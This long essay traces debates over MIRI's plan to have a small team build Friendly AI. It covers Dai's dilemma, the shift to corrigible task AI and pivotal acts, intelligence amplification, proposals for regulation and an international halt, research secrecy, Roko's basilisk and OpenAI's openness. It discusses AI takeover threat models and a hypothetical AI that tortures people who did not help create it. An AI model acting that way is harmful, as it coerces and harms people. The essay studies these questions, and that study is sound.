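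Yudkowsky himself had written that the outside view works better than the inside view when problems resemble one another, people tend to be too optimistic, and unexpected troubles are common. Dai asked whether anyone thought this rule did not apply in this case.

One commenter replied that philosophy only looks unsuccessful because people stop calling a problem philosophical once they solve it. Dai thought the problems that had moved into science were mostly ones whose answers people could check by proof or experiment. The answers to the questions in a Friendly AI design did not seem checkable in this way.

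Yudkowsky argued that the true answers to hard philosophical problems would probably fit on a page once the confusion was cleared up. He also saw no reason to judge his chances by the record of philosophers whose methods were nothing like his own. Dai answered that a short solution can still be very hard to find. Whether P equals NP, for example, is a yes-or-no question, yet it is one of the most famous open problems in computer science. Dai added that since nobody knows how to prove a philosophical answer, people can only become confident in it slowly, by trying and failing to find holes in it.

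Dai said he was afraid that Yudkowsky would solve the problems incorrectly and believe he had solved them correctly, not that he would fail and waste his donors' money. Dai had already disputed several of Yudkowsky's philosophical positions, including one on metaethics, and he noted that ideas as impressive as Bayesian decision theory had turned out to have gaps that their inventors missed. Yudkowsky's defence does not address this fear, because someone who wrongly believed his methods were better could give the same defence.

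Christiano questioned whether a good outcome required solving such problems at all. He suggested that developers might build machines that pursued what people would want after longer thought, or that left their owners in control and able to correct course. He argued that there are usually many ways to reach a goal, and that it would be surprising if all of them required the same impossible step. Dai replied that less patient developers would keep deploying new systems while the careful ones were still working out how to control them. Christiano's point was a serious challenge to the philosophical half of Dai's argument, but not a defence of MIRI's plan. He said he disagreed with Yudkowsky about much of this too.

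Shulman also doubted that so much depended on a small team. In a LessWrong discussion that summer of whether MIRI had a "medium probability" of success, he gave reasons to reject the view that the world was almost certainly doomed but that, if it survived, MIRI would quite likely have made the difference. He argued that if 10 to 50 people could solve AI safety in less than 50 years, a few hundred AIs not much smarter than humans but running 1,200 times faster should manage it in under a month. He added that much of the AI profession could join the effort as the danger became visible. Dai doubted the argument about fast AIs, because they might be much better at technical problems than at philosophical ones. Shulman still thought MIRI was worth funding, since even a small reduction in the risk would be very valuable.

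By October, Karnofsky had reached the blunter conclusion that the problem was too hard for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained, and needed a large, decentralised community of brilliant academics. Muehlhauser said people very commonly asked how a non-profit could build a Friendly AI before the rest of the world built AGI, and called this "quite a reasonable objection". Yudkowsky said he did not really think in those terms, but saw a problem and tried to direct resources towards it.

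### Pointless or reckless

In 2025 Dai drew these objections together into a dilemma. He had published most of its parts by August 2013, so it does not depend on hindsight. It goes as follows:

1. A team should launch a world-altering AI only if it has good reason to be confident that the AI is safe, because it may get no second chance.
2. The design may contain dangers that the team cannot easily see, even if the problem turns out to be easier than expected.
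3. A small team working quickly and in secret cannot check for enough of these dangers to justify that confidence.
4. If the team recognises this, it will never launch, and the plan is pointless.
5. If it launches anyway, it is reckless.

Shulman's argument helps with the last step but not the fourth. A team that stops does no harm by launching, but it also produces no Friendly AI. To answer the objection that the plan is pointless, its defenders have to show that the research was worth doing even if the team never finished.

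One commenter on *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* pointed out that MIRI could hand its mathematics to the wider academic world if the problem proved too hard for a small team. Muehlhauser asked Dai whether he would prefer an AI with 120 points of safety effort behind it to one with 40. Dai was not sure, because an almost Friendly AI might do something much worse than an AI with no interest in people, such as creating suffering on a vast scale. Muehlhauser gave Karnofsky this possibility as one of his reasons for doing technical research, which he hoped would show how close such disasters lay to success. Dai also thought the research had an immediate drawback, because it could bring AGI sooner. The plan might have produced useful knowledge, but that knowledge would have had to outweigh this drawback.

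Dai's comparison with cryptography applies to the third step. When cryptographers choose a standard algorithm for public use, dozens of teams submit designs and attack one another's, and other researchers join in. A participant in the 2012 discussion thought this would be a good model for Friendly AI if the builders had enough people and money, which they probably would not. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai added that even this process fails. Researchers have published security proofs for widely used systems and discovered years later that a proof rested on a false assumption, for instance about what an attacker could do. This has happened even though cryptography is simpler and much better understood than Friendly AI, and its researchers have every incentive to expose mistakes.

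Yudkowsky admired the same profession. He complained to Karnofsky that people who invented theories of Friendly AI almost never tried to break them the way anyone trained in computer security would. But he saw this as a habit for individual researchers to learn. Karnofsky replied that whole fields often have this ability when their members do not, and Yudkowsky agreed that people have an incentive to criticise other people's theories. That concession favours Dai, because a closed team can recruit self-critical people but gives up most of the outsiders who would gain from proving them wrong.

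A commenter who had spent years working towards a task AI thought Dai's comparison proved too much. Many people wrongly trust security systems they built themselves, but an expert can still know that a system is safe against certain kinds of attack. This is true, so a small team could in principle have known some important things about its design. But a sovereign AI would need a much broader guarantee, and its makers could not replace it as easily as a broken cipher.

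Byrnes made the strongest reply to the dilemma, which was that every available plan had these faults. This challenges the first step, because a team that knows somebody else is about to launch only needs to be confident that its own AI is safer than the alternative. If the team's design had a one in three chance of turning out well, and the world's chance without it were one in ten, launching would be the better choice even though it would probably end in disaster. Yudkowsky described a similar standard in 2013, in which the developers would press "the big green Run button" once a calculation showed that further human supervision would lead to worse results than running the AI.

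This gives the team a position between pointless and reckless, but it removes the reassurance that Shulman had offered. A team that launches because waiting is worse has given up very high standards of proof. It also has to judge its own chances against everyone else's, and any of several competing teams could make that calculation in its own favour. When a commenter defended launching in an emergency, Dai answered that people tend to think of themselves as good and careful and of others as evil and reckless.

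The plans also differed in how serious their faults were. Dai would have been more comfortable, though still worried about unknown dangers, if thousands of leading researchers had examined a design over years or decades, within institutions that helped to correct for bias. A large public project could have missed fewer problems than a small team, though Byrnes is right that it would still have missed some, and more people could have refused their consent. But it would have been slow and its results would have leaked, so the comparison depends on how much time there was. In 2014, MIRI still forecast that smarter-than-human AI was probably decades away. On that forecast, nobody in 2013 had to choose between a small secret team and immediate disaster, and the reply that all plans were equally bad was weaker then than it may have become since.

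### From sovereign AI to task AI

MIRI never reached the point of deciding whether to launch. Before it gave up on building, it changed what it hoped somebody would build. The Open Philanthropy transcript contains an early sign of this change. Yudkowsky thought a team might one day know roughly what coherent extrapolated volition required but feel very unsure of getting it right at the first attempt. The team might then build a weaker system with people in the loop. He added that it should use such a system to get out of that precarious situation, not to "immediately go off and optimize the galaxy".

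The task AI turned this fallback into the main plan. In the thread under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, the participant who guessed that the switch happened in 2016 remembered the new aim as a minimal AI for science and engineering. It would be "corrigible", meaning it would accept correction from its operators, who would use it to stabilise the world. A team, probably of uploaded human minds, would then solve the full problem of Friendliness. The sovereign AI was still the final goal, but people would have much longer to build it.

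The AI-generated summary in the same thread puts the change a little earlier. It dates Yudkowsky's article on task AI to June 2015, on Arbital, a website he used to explain alignment ideas. It also suggests, with little direct evidence, that Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* prompted the change by distinguishing a "sovereign" from a "genie" that carries out commands. By the same account, MIRI set out the new plan publicly in November 2017. Under this plan, a project with strong security and an unusually good understanding of its own system would build a minimal aligned AGI and use it to end the period of acute danger. So the change probably happened between 2014 and 2017, with the idea most likely dating from 2015 and the first full public statement from 2017.

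The proposal to build a task AI, which does one job and then waits for instructions, met some of the earlier objections. Such a machine does not need final answers to every question about human values, and Dai said he would put less weight on philosophical mistakes if he were arguing against one. It would still depend on some philosophy, such as decision theory. A small group would still have had to work fast and in secret, and would have held enormous power over people who had not agreed to it.

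Dai also doubted that there was a good task to give the AI. If an AI destroyed every GPU, he argued, people would start building new ones the next day and the race would resume. He said Yudkowsky had a different task in mind and had kept it secret, but he thought that task had similar problems. The public has never been able to examine it, so this part of the plan had even less outside scrutiny than the rest.

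Habryka suggested that Shulman's prediction had come true when MIRI abandoned its confidential research of 2017 to 2020. Unlike many organisations, MIRI did stop, but it did so because the work was not succeeding. That is an easier decision than the one Shulman described. A team with a working design that it could not quite prove safe, and with competitors close behind, would have had far more reason to continue.

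Habryka also calls MIRI's current aim, an international halt to AI development, a pivotal act, though governments would carry it out and it would not require AI.

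## The alternatives: smarter humans, delay and public persuasion

MIRI's present aim, an international halt to AI development, resembles advice it received two decades earlier. In a 2004 message that he quotes in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai suggested that MIRI could perhaps do more good by "highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI". He also wanted it to study human cognition and plan for intelligence amplification, so that it would be ready when the technology arrived. By 2011 he was also proposing to delay AI, and the case for smarter humans depends heavily on that delay.

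### The case for smarter humans first

The idea of amplifying human intelligence is older than the institute. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge listed several ways technology might produce superhuman intelligence, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely a much easier road than pure AI, because building up from a mind that already works should be easier than first finding out what a mind is and then building one. Most of the projects he suggested involved computers and networks, such as letting teams of a human and a computer enter chess tournaments. He did not want less money for AI research, and his argument that amplification was easier gave no reason to hold AI back.

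Dai made a safety argument on LessWrong in 2011. He assumed that humanity would eventually want a Friendly superintelligence, because a world with nothing smarter than present-day humans seemed unlikely to stay stable for billions of years. People could try to build the superintelligence from scratch, or they could improve human minds first and let the smarter humans build it.

Which strategy was better depended on how intelligent the builders had to be. Dai thought humans were at best just barely smart enough to build an unfriendly superintelligence, and he would have been surprised if a Friendly one took no more intelligence than that. If it does take more, there is a range of ability in which people can build only the dangerous kind, and humans may be in that range now. He pictured the risk of an accident as an upside-down U, rising as people become able to build a superintelligence and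 falling as they become able enough to build a safe one.

Dai therefore proposed investing in cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people with an IQ of 180 or above, while trying to delay all significant AI projects until those people grew up. He also mentioned drugs, neurosurgery and brain emulation (running a scanned human brain as software).

Finally, Dai thought that human values were more likely to have at least some influence on the future after a disastrous attempt at amplification than after a failed attempt at Friendly AI. Ordinary humans could still lose control, because an enhanced person could seize power too, but that person would at least begin with human motives.

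### How much smarter, and how soon

Shulman had described the most promising biological method, iterated embryo selection, in 2009. The Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry *Iterated embryo selection* credits him with the current form of the idea, though an essentially identical one may already have existed. Technicians would sequence embryos and pick those with the best genetic prospects for some trait. They would then turn stem cells from those embryos into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and select again. Several generations of selection would take a fraction of the time a human takes to mature. The main obstacle is making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells.

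The repetition matters because a single round achieves little. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern Branwen estimated that, with the methods of 2016 and 2017, choosing the best of ten embryos could add at most about 9 IQ points. Dai had in mind people 80 points above average.

The institute thought this work was important. On 30 October 2013, MIRI (2013) announced a preprint on embryo selection by Shulman and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years, and much larger ones if eggs and sperm from stem cells became usable in humans. MIRI wrote in the announcement that iterated embryo selection might be the only form of intelligence amplification, apart from brain emulation, strong enough to substantially shift the odds of getting Friendly AI first.

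Cloning looked more direct, and in another LessWrong post Dai estimated that making 10,000 clones of the mathematician John von Neumann would cost about $100 billion, or $10 million each. That was comparable to the cost of the Apollo programme and about 0.25 per cent of a year's gross world product. One commenter replied that nobody could yet clone a human, and that even if cloning worked as well in humans as it had for Dolly the sheep, each success would come with huge numbers of miscarriages, early deaths and damaged children. Another pointed out that if genes account for only half of the variation in intelligence, the clones of a one-in-a-billion genius would be closer to one-in-500 in intelligence.

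Dai's cloning plan also shared a fault with the plan he was criticising. He expected the country that carried it out to have a reasonable chance of gaining an insurmountable technological lead, and with it much control over what followed. A government would hold that power instead of a small non-profit, but most of the world would still not have agreed to it.

### The replies to amplification

Yudkowsky had considered amplifying human intelligence at the start of his career but chose AI instead, for reasons he gave in a chapter of the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky 2008). He took uploading as the extreme case. He argued that simulating a brain neuron by neuron needs far more computing power than the brain has, and that improving the simulation requires knowing in detail how the brain produces intelligence. Anyone who knew that could probably have built an AI already.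 He compared amplification to enlarging a bird until it can carry passengers, which is harder than building a Boeing 747 from scratch.

He did not think more modest enhancement would help much. Raising an average person's IQ to 140 would not produce anyone smarter than the smartest people already alive, and the same effort might be better spent finding a very smart person to work on the problem. Enhancing someone well beyond the human range has its own dangers, since small changes in brain chemistry can cause serious mental illness and a deranged genius might build a self-improving AI.

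Yudkowsky's main objection was about timing. He argued that waiting for enhanced humans would fail catastrophically if AI came first, whereas working on Friendly AI would do no harm if enhanced humans came first. He feared that biology would be slow, that regulators would refuse experiments on humans, and that even geniuses would need years to learn their subject. But he was not strongly confident that Friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancing humans. If somebody found a safe and powerful way to do that, he wrote, "I may switch jobs". At the end of his chapter, he still thought humanity would end up taking the AI route.

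In 2011 Dai answered the point about timing. If an unfriendly AI is about as hard to achieve as amplification and a Friendly one is much harder, Dai argued, then work on Friendly AI does harm, because it takes people and money away from amplification and may help somebody build an unfriendly AI. Yudkowsky himself later took the view that most of what a Friendly AI team learned would be about building AI in general, which supports the second of these reasons.

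For a while, others seemed to agree with Dai. Justin Shovelain, another member of the community, privately circulated a document arguing for amplification first and reported that most of its two dozen readers agreed or nearly agreed. Muehlhauser used Shovelain's notes for a reply on LessWrong in 2013. He doubted that Friendly AI needed people with an IQ above 200. He thought people in the range of 130 to 170 could work it out in 50 to 150 years, provided they were not racing against the easier problem of unfriendly AI. If they failed, he expected it to be for lack of rationality or philosophical skill, and he was not convinced that either kept rising with IQ beyond about 140.

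He thought the most important consideration was that powerful amplification would spread, speeding up economic growth and science in general. He reluctantly leaned towards thinking that a slower-growing world had a better chance of getting Friendly AI. One commenter thought that a team with an IQ of 150 might well produce a design it believed to be Friendly, and that he should have asked how often such a team would be right compared with a smarter one. This was close to Dai's own worry about people solving a problem incorrectly without noticing.

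Byrnes developed the point about general acceleration in 2025, in the comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. He thought existing geniuses had done more to advance unfriendly AI than Friendly AI, so the simplest expectation was that a world with more of them would make faster progress on both and reach the same probable disaster sooner. He then considered three replies Dai might make. People somewhat smarter than today's geniuses might see the danger, but in his experience intelligence and good judgement about AI seemed largely unrelated. Smarter executives and politicians might make better decisions, but millions of people are already smarter than those in charge, and a few thousand more would not change how leaders get their positions. Parents might be able to select for personality as well, but the science for that does not exist, and in December 2025 he added that there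 was no reason to expect parents to choose truth-seeking children over ambitious ones.

Byrnes is persuasive about motives, but Dai's argument was mainly about ability. If nobody alive can make a superintelligence safe, speeding up today's researchers does nothing for safety, while much smarter researchers might have a chance. But they would have to succeed before somebody else built an unsafe AI, and intelligence amplification by itself would make that happen sooner. The proposal therefore depends on delaying AI, as Dai's original version did, and Byrnes has the stronger case if delay is impossible.

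### Regulation and delay before 2015

Few of the early writers who took superhuman AI seriously thought anyone could stop it. Vinge argued that every advance in automation gives such an advantage in business, war or even art that a law against it merely ensures somebody else gets it first. He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. Even Bill Joy, the computer scientist who called for relinquishing dangerous technologies in *Wired* magazine in 2000, doubted that a ban would work.

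A more detailed debate took place on the SL4 mailing list in May 2003, where *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) criticised the institute for ignoring politics. Later that month Hibbard set out three possible policies towards AI: prohibit it, allow it without regulation (the position he attributed to Yudkowsky's institute), or allow it with regulation. He considered a ban technically impossible and politically unlikely. But he thought unregulated AI would almost certainly be unsafe, because wealthy organisations would own the most powerful machines and give them goals such as profit or military power. He saw regulation as the best of three bad choices, but would not have started it until machines showed real intelligence, which he expected to take decades.

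Yudkowsky replied that the real danger was people destroying the world by accident. He knew of no rules that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood the problem well enough to write those rules themselves. Inspectors could not tell whether a design was safe by looking at it. Regulation would suit a world in which AI improved gradually and many groups had similar systems, but he expected a hard takeoff from a single self-improving program.

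Yudkowsky also asked for "one specific regulation", detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe outcome if a government tried to do so. He said that no supporter of regulation had yet met this challenge. Hibbard replied three days later with a rule for any machine that learns and can perform more than a set number of operations per second. He guessed 10<sup>15</sup> for the threshold. The rule would allow such a machine only one initial goal, human happiness, which it would recognise from faces, voices and body language.

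To enforce this, Hibbard proposed putting a device in every powerful chip that would shut the chip down if it ran in a large cluster without an inspection certificate. The government would restrict the most powerful chips to certified data centres, pay informers, and run a safe AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Treaties would create an international inspection body like the one for nuclear energy. A milder version would license private projects and place inspectors in their design teams. He admitted that the scheme would break down if human-level intelligence needed only a ten-thousandth of his threshold.

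The weak part of Hibbard's proposal is its goal, which is open to Yudkowsky's objection about an AI that manufactures smiling faces. The enforcement scheme is much better, and later proposals to control AI through chips and data centres resemble it. It would also have worked without an agreed theory of safe design if the rule had simply banned such machines. Yudkowsky mostly replied that it would be difficult to force people to build a Friendly AI, which is a good reason to doubt Hibbard's rule but not to doubt a ban. He even agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, because people who did not understand intelligence might use them to reach AI by brute force.

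Yudkowsky argued against a ban in his 2008 chapter, which sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs only one group, such as a team with enough money, while a majoritarian strategy needs most people and a unanimous one needs everybody. He wrote that slowing a dangerous technology usually takes a majority, and that halting it tends to require an impossible unanimity. If the first superintelligence could decide the future, a single defector could ruin any agreement. He thought that building the first AI and making it Friendly was technically very hard, but that one group could do it, and that a hundred million dollars was vastly easier to obtain than global political change.

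Yudkowsky allowed that a political movement could work if its members had decades and would give their lives to it. He overstated the difficulty in one respect, because only a few organisations can make advanced chips or pay for very large computers. As long as dangerous AI needs them, governments can enforce a halt without everyone's cooperation. Hibbard noticed in 2003 that chip factories are far less widespread than chips. Byrnes still rejects the premise that dangerous AI needs this hardware, since he thinks superintelligence will need ideas more than computing power.

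The institute made some effort to reach the public. Emerson (2004), in *The SIAI Voice*, announced a website called *3 Laws Unsafe*, timed to the July 2004 release of the film *I, Robot*, which drew on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots. The site was meant to correct a popular idea about safe AI rather than to obtain a law. Yudkowsky was also wary of sudden attention from scientists. In the closing pages of his 2008 chapter, he imagined the Gates Foundation offering a hundred million dollars for research on Friendly AI, and a thousand scientists rewriting their grant proposals to get it without caring about the problem. He wanted more funding for the field, but for young researchers who had become interested on their own.

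### The turn to policy

MIRI turned to politics after its own research had failed. In 2018 it still told supporters that it aimed to make direct progress on alignment and was not doing outreach. In 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, an essay listing reasons to expect disaster. According to the AI-generated history in the thread under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, he still believed that a pivotal act was necessary but saw no realistic way to carry one out. In 2023 MIRI made policy its first priority and communication its second. It gave research lower priority because research now seemed unlikely to succeed in time unless governments slowed AI development.

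Dai does not recall the institute saying, while it pursued its earlier plans, that nobody should build AGI. He would have judged those plans less harshly if it had. A group can try to build something and also tell the world that nobody should, although listeners may find this hard to believe. In the same thread, Habryka described MIRI's current plan as an international ban, perhaps followed by a programme of intelligence amplification. This combines Dai's two main proposals from 2011.

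In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares took the case to a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In October the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, organised the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Dai pointed out that these conditions would have ruled out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's own 2013 plan. No international halt is in force, and the leading companies are still building more capable systems.

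Not everyone who supports the statement opposes building AGI in every circumstance. One signatory told Dai that no one should build it, but that if somebody was going to do so anyway, it might be right to build an aligned one first, an exception that makes up nearly all of the old argument for Friendly AI.

People who worry about AI still disagree about whether a halt is worth pursuing. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a LessWrong post from about the time of the statement, compares international coordination to stop the race with efforts to make the outcome go well despite it. It argues that the second approach received far more money, so extra effort on a halt could be worthwhile even for people who thought a halt unlikely to succeed. Many of these people were still reluctant to say publicly that a halt would be good. The post partly blames people who want the status of building superintelligence themselves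 and who influence their sincere colleagues.

A commenter who was working for a halt gave a more charitable explanation. Many researchers have followed the arguments for expecting disaster and do not find all of them convincing. Some also fear that a long pause would become unstable or create a stifling bureaucracy, or that governments will not agree to one until they have seen a frightening demonstration. Researchers with this last fear may want to build more capable systems first and use them to persuade world leaders. The commenter hoped the book would make it easier to tell friends and powerful people that AI might kill everyone, but did not expect that alone to change decisions at the companies.

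### Whether the alternatives were workable

Amplification was never ready to use. In 2011 nobody could clone a person or run iterated embryo selection, and a child born through either method would have needed about 20 years to grow up and more time to learn the subject. MIRI's 2014 forecast allowed enough time for this, but the much shorter one its researchers gave in 2023 did not. Amplification was therefore more promising when MIRI passed it over than when MIRI began to reconsider it.

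The public might have rejected embryo selection. *Iterated embryo selection* reports surveys in which 13 to 28 per cent approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compared this with attitudes to in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which became much more popular after the first IVF baby was born in 1978. The comparison is encouraging, but it does not show that approval would also have risen for a practice many people associate with eugenics.

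Very few people seem to have tried to amplify human intelligence. One researcher commenting on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* thought for about a decade that he could contribute more elsewhere. He now considers this a mistake because almost nobody was working on amplification seriously. In recent years, when he told people that the field needed talent and funding, several assumed that MIRI was already doing the work. Dai suspects that Yudkowsky's optimism about Friendly AI discouraged others from working on amplification, but has no direct evidence.

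A halt would have been hard to obtain in 2004 or 2013, when most people had never seen a machine do anything that suggested the danger. Politicians were not entirely out of reach, since people on SL4 were arguing in 2003 about testimony before a congressional committee. But the institute did not run a serious political campaign in those years, so it never tested its belief that one would fail. The difficulties of the present campaign don't show that an earlier one would have failed, because AI companies now have far more money and influence to defend.

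In 2004, Dai asked the institute only to plan for amplification until the technology arrived, so his advice didn't require new biology or an agreement between governments. The institute could have started planning immediately and done more to explain the danger to the public, though the publicity might have made AI more attractive to people who wanted to build it.

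## Secrecy and closed research

MIRI worried that its technical work, as well as its warnings, might speed up AI. A result that helps someone align an AI may also help someone build one, and the researcher who finds it often can't tell whether it will. From 2018, MIRI therefore kept most of its new results private. In 2010, Yudkowsky had tried to contain a dangerous idea by deleting a post from LessWrong, but the post became famous.

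### The argument for secrecy

In its 2018 update, MIRI explained the problem by comparing interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound, so the user knows how large the rounding error can be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but not faster, so publishing it could not have sped up anyone's computing. Probability theory had wider effects, because researchers relied on it when they discovered machine learning, even though a programmer can build a network that recognises cats without thinking much about probability.

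MIRI wanted to spread a theory of alignment as widely as possible if it turned out to resemble interval arithmetic, but publishing one that resembled probability theory might help careless developers reach AGI sooner. MIRI thought it would be very hard to tell which kind of theory it had, because an insight's consequences might take five or ten years to appear. It therefore favoured long delays before publication.

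MIRI acknowledged that this argument was weaker if AGI was close. A new theory would then have little time to influence how companies built their systems, and its main effect would be on safety. But MIRI's researchers disagreed about how close AGI was, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was close.

MIRI also defended secrecy on psychological grounds. It said that researchers who knew an alignment idea might help someone build AGI tended to avoid thinking of such ideas, because they would first have to work out whether each one was safe to mention. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone understood that the discussions would stay private. David Manheim, commenting on LessWrong, recognised the problem from biosecurity, where people avoid discussing some defences in public because the discussion could give attackers ideas. MIRI's evidence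 was its researchers' own impressions, which do not show that they found better ideas.

People still disagree about how far alignment can be separated from the rest of AI research. In a 2026 discussion of Ngo's retrospective, one commenter asked what insight from agent foundations would help with alignment without also making AI more capable. Ngo thinks this kind of research favours alignment much more than other kinds do, but he conceded a deep gap in his explanation of why. If alignment research cannot be separated from capabilities research, MIRI had good reason to fear publishing its work. But secrecy could then only postpone the problem, because MIRI's results would be useful only if they reached the people building AI.

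### The deletion of Roko's post

In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko argued that a powerful enough AI might have a reason to torture people who had imagined it but had not helped create it. He drew on theories of decision-making in which agents can make threats and promises without meeting. If people today could foresee the punishment, they might help build the AI, which would give it a reason to be the kind that punishes. Reading the argument was supposedly enough to put someone in danger, so people named it Roko's basilisk, after a mythical reptile that kills with a glance.

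Most users rejected the argument, according to LessWrong's *Roko's Basilisk*. Once the AI existed, it would gain nothing by torturing people for decisions they had already made. Some decision theories allow an agent to carry out such threats, but the two sides would need a great deal of shared information and trust, which people do not have with an AI that does not yet exist.

Roko meant the post as an objection to the institute's design. He feared that an AI carrying out humanity's extrapolated wishes might punish people who had known about the danger and done too little about it, and he wanted a design that could not threaten them. Another user said such threats would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates instead of donations, and Roko answered that he was on the side of the mob. Many later accounts describe his argument as an attempt to frighten people into giving money.

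Yudkowsky publicly called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. He later said that he had not thought the argument was correct, but had been shocked that someone who believed he had found an idea that harmed its readers would immediately publish it.

Users quickly objected to the deletion. One argued that nobody could tell whether a blog post would raise or lower the chance of an AI disaster, let alone by how much. This user warned that without nearly bulletproof reasoning, the same excuse could justify almost anything, and that the deletion would make the community look paranoid, which might do more harm than the post. Another user, David Gerard, thought the main damage was to trust. Readers had not expected posts to disappear from LessWrong, and would now suspect bad faith when anything went missing. A lawyer in the discussion was less troubled, because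 a website owner has far less power than a government and people could publish elsewhere. The most extreme protest was in *How to Lose 100 Karma in 6 Hours*, whose author claimed to have raised the risk of human extinction by 0.0001 per cent in retaliation for a later deletion.

The ban also encouraged deference. One reader took Yudkowsky's word that the post was dangerous, because Yudkowsky knew far more about AI. Another pointed out that anyone who believed in suppressing the idea would also withhold the evidence about it, so outsiders should expect to be missing something. This left readers with little basis for judging the danger except their opinion of Yudkowsky.

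Within months, a researcher whose work Roko had drawn on called the deletion a mistake because it had led more people to read about the idea, though the researcher still thought most people would be better off not knowing it. Yudkowsky admitted that he had "botched" the attempt and should have privately asked Roko to take the post down. Roko replied that he would have done so.

The argument resumed in 2026 in the comments on Ngo's retrospective. A commenter who had been a research associate at the institute in 2010 thought that Roko's post resembled other ideas people were discussing then, and that hardly anyone would remember it if Yudkowsky had not overreacted. Drawing attention to something by trying to hide it is known as the Streisand effect. Another commenter defended the deletion, arguing that publishing a supposedly harmful idea was stupid if Roko believed in it and unkind if he didn't,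 and that bloggers delete things all the time without causing a scandal. Someone else pointed out that LessWrong was by then a community forum, not Yudkowsky's personal blog, and that Roko had written a full post, not a comment.

A comment in *Where can I read about the Roko's Basilisk drama* (2022) blames RationalWiki, a site often hostile to LessWrong, for spreading the basilisk story to the press. RationalWiki ranked high in Google's results, so journalists who looked up LessWrong found the story there and repeated it. This account is plausible, but it does not clear Yudkowsky of responsibility. According to the same comment, RationalWiki's editors concluded that the idea must be his darkest secret because he had deleted it.

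The episode is weaker evidence about secrecy in general because, as one LessWrong user pointed out in a later discussion, people hear about censorship mainly when it fails. Moderators of a large technology forum on Reddit had removed every post about the carmaker Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed. Yudkowsky drew attention to something readers had already seen, a common mistake that a research group avoids if it never publishes the idea.

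### Openness at OpenAI

In December 2015, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that promised to share any patents with the world and to encourage its researchers to publish their work. Musk and Altman argued in interviews that the best protection against the misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible. They reasoned that no one person could then dominate everyone else, and that most people would have good intentions and could restrain the few who did not.

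Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger close to the LessWrong community, replied that month in *Should AI Be Open?* He considered the possibility that AI would pass quickly from human to superhuman ability and be harder to control than to build. While a careful developer stopped to work on controlling it, a careless one could take the published design and run it at once. Openness would therefore let the most careless person in the world determine how soon it was run. Alexander acknowledged that openness would have a real benefit if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, because sharing it would stop any one group from gaining too much power.

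Yudkowsky had given Karnofsky a similar reason in 2013 for keeping the work on Friendly AI within a small team. Ngo wrote in 2026 that making AGI "open" was close to the opposite of what the early rationalists, the community around LessWrong, had wanted.

OpenAI's leaders accepted Alexander's point before the public knew they had. Messages disclosed in the court case *Musk v. Altman* show that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the rival company DeepMind, confronted Musk with the essay. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, wrote to his colleagues in January 2016 that it would "make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He took the "open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and thought it was fine not to share the science. He wanted to share everything in the short term because it helped with recruitment, and Musk agreed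 with him.

OpenAI did become less open. In 2019 it at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and when it released GPT-4 in 2023 it gave no details of the model's size or training, citing both safety and competition. Outsiders find it hard to tell these motives apart, since a company would keep valuable methods from its rivals even if it had no concern about safety. Secrecy also did not slow OpenAI's own work. Alexander's argument was a reason to keep powerful methods from careless people, but it did not ensure that those who kept the methods would use them safely.

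### The closed programme of 2017 to 2020

MIRI had been considering several lines of research at once since 2015, and *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) announced that it had begun new ones that year. The ideas came from Yudkowsky, Soares and Benya Fallenstein, another MIRI researcher, who had started a forerunner of the programme in about 2015. The team looked for an alternative to gradient descent and for parts of thinking that people could build transparently, and it experimented with alignment problems deeper than any that researchers had yet tested in software.

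The researchers wrote programs to test their intuitions, many of them in Haskell, a language with close links to mathematical logic. Their goal was what MIRI called "deconfusion", which meant being able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Good engineers could contribute to this work, whereas the earlier work had needed a rare kind of mathematician. MIRI did not expect the programs to compete with ordinary machine learning, and said its new algorithms would not be able to classify pictures of cats any time soon.

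In November 2018, MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Researchers could now share an idea with colleagues before deciding whether it was safe to release.

Apart from the danger and the freedom to think, MIRI's main reason for keeping its research private was speed. MIRI believed that its unfinished ideas were of little use to anyone else, just as most scientists could wait for James Clerk Maxwell to reduce Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of notes on electricity and magnetism to a few equations. Writing papers took time, and researchers who expected an audience spent effort on how their work would look. Secrecy also let MIRI choose later which results to develop and whom to tell. It had not adopted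 the policy years earlier because it had needed to do more outreach and had less money.

MIRI expected its secrecy policy to have substantial drawbacks. The policy would make it harder to attract and assess new researchers, get useful criticism from visitors and persuade donors that the work was worth supporting. MIRI would also lose collaborators who were studying the same problems. It still expected the policy to speed up its research overall. Soares added that he was describing his own thinking, not offering an argument that should persuade any rational person in his position, so readers could understand the decision but had little to test.

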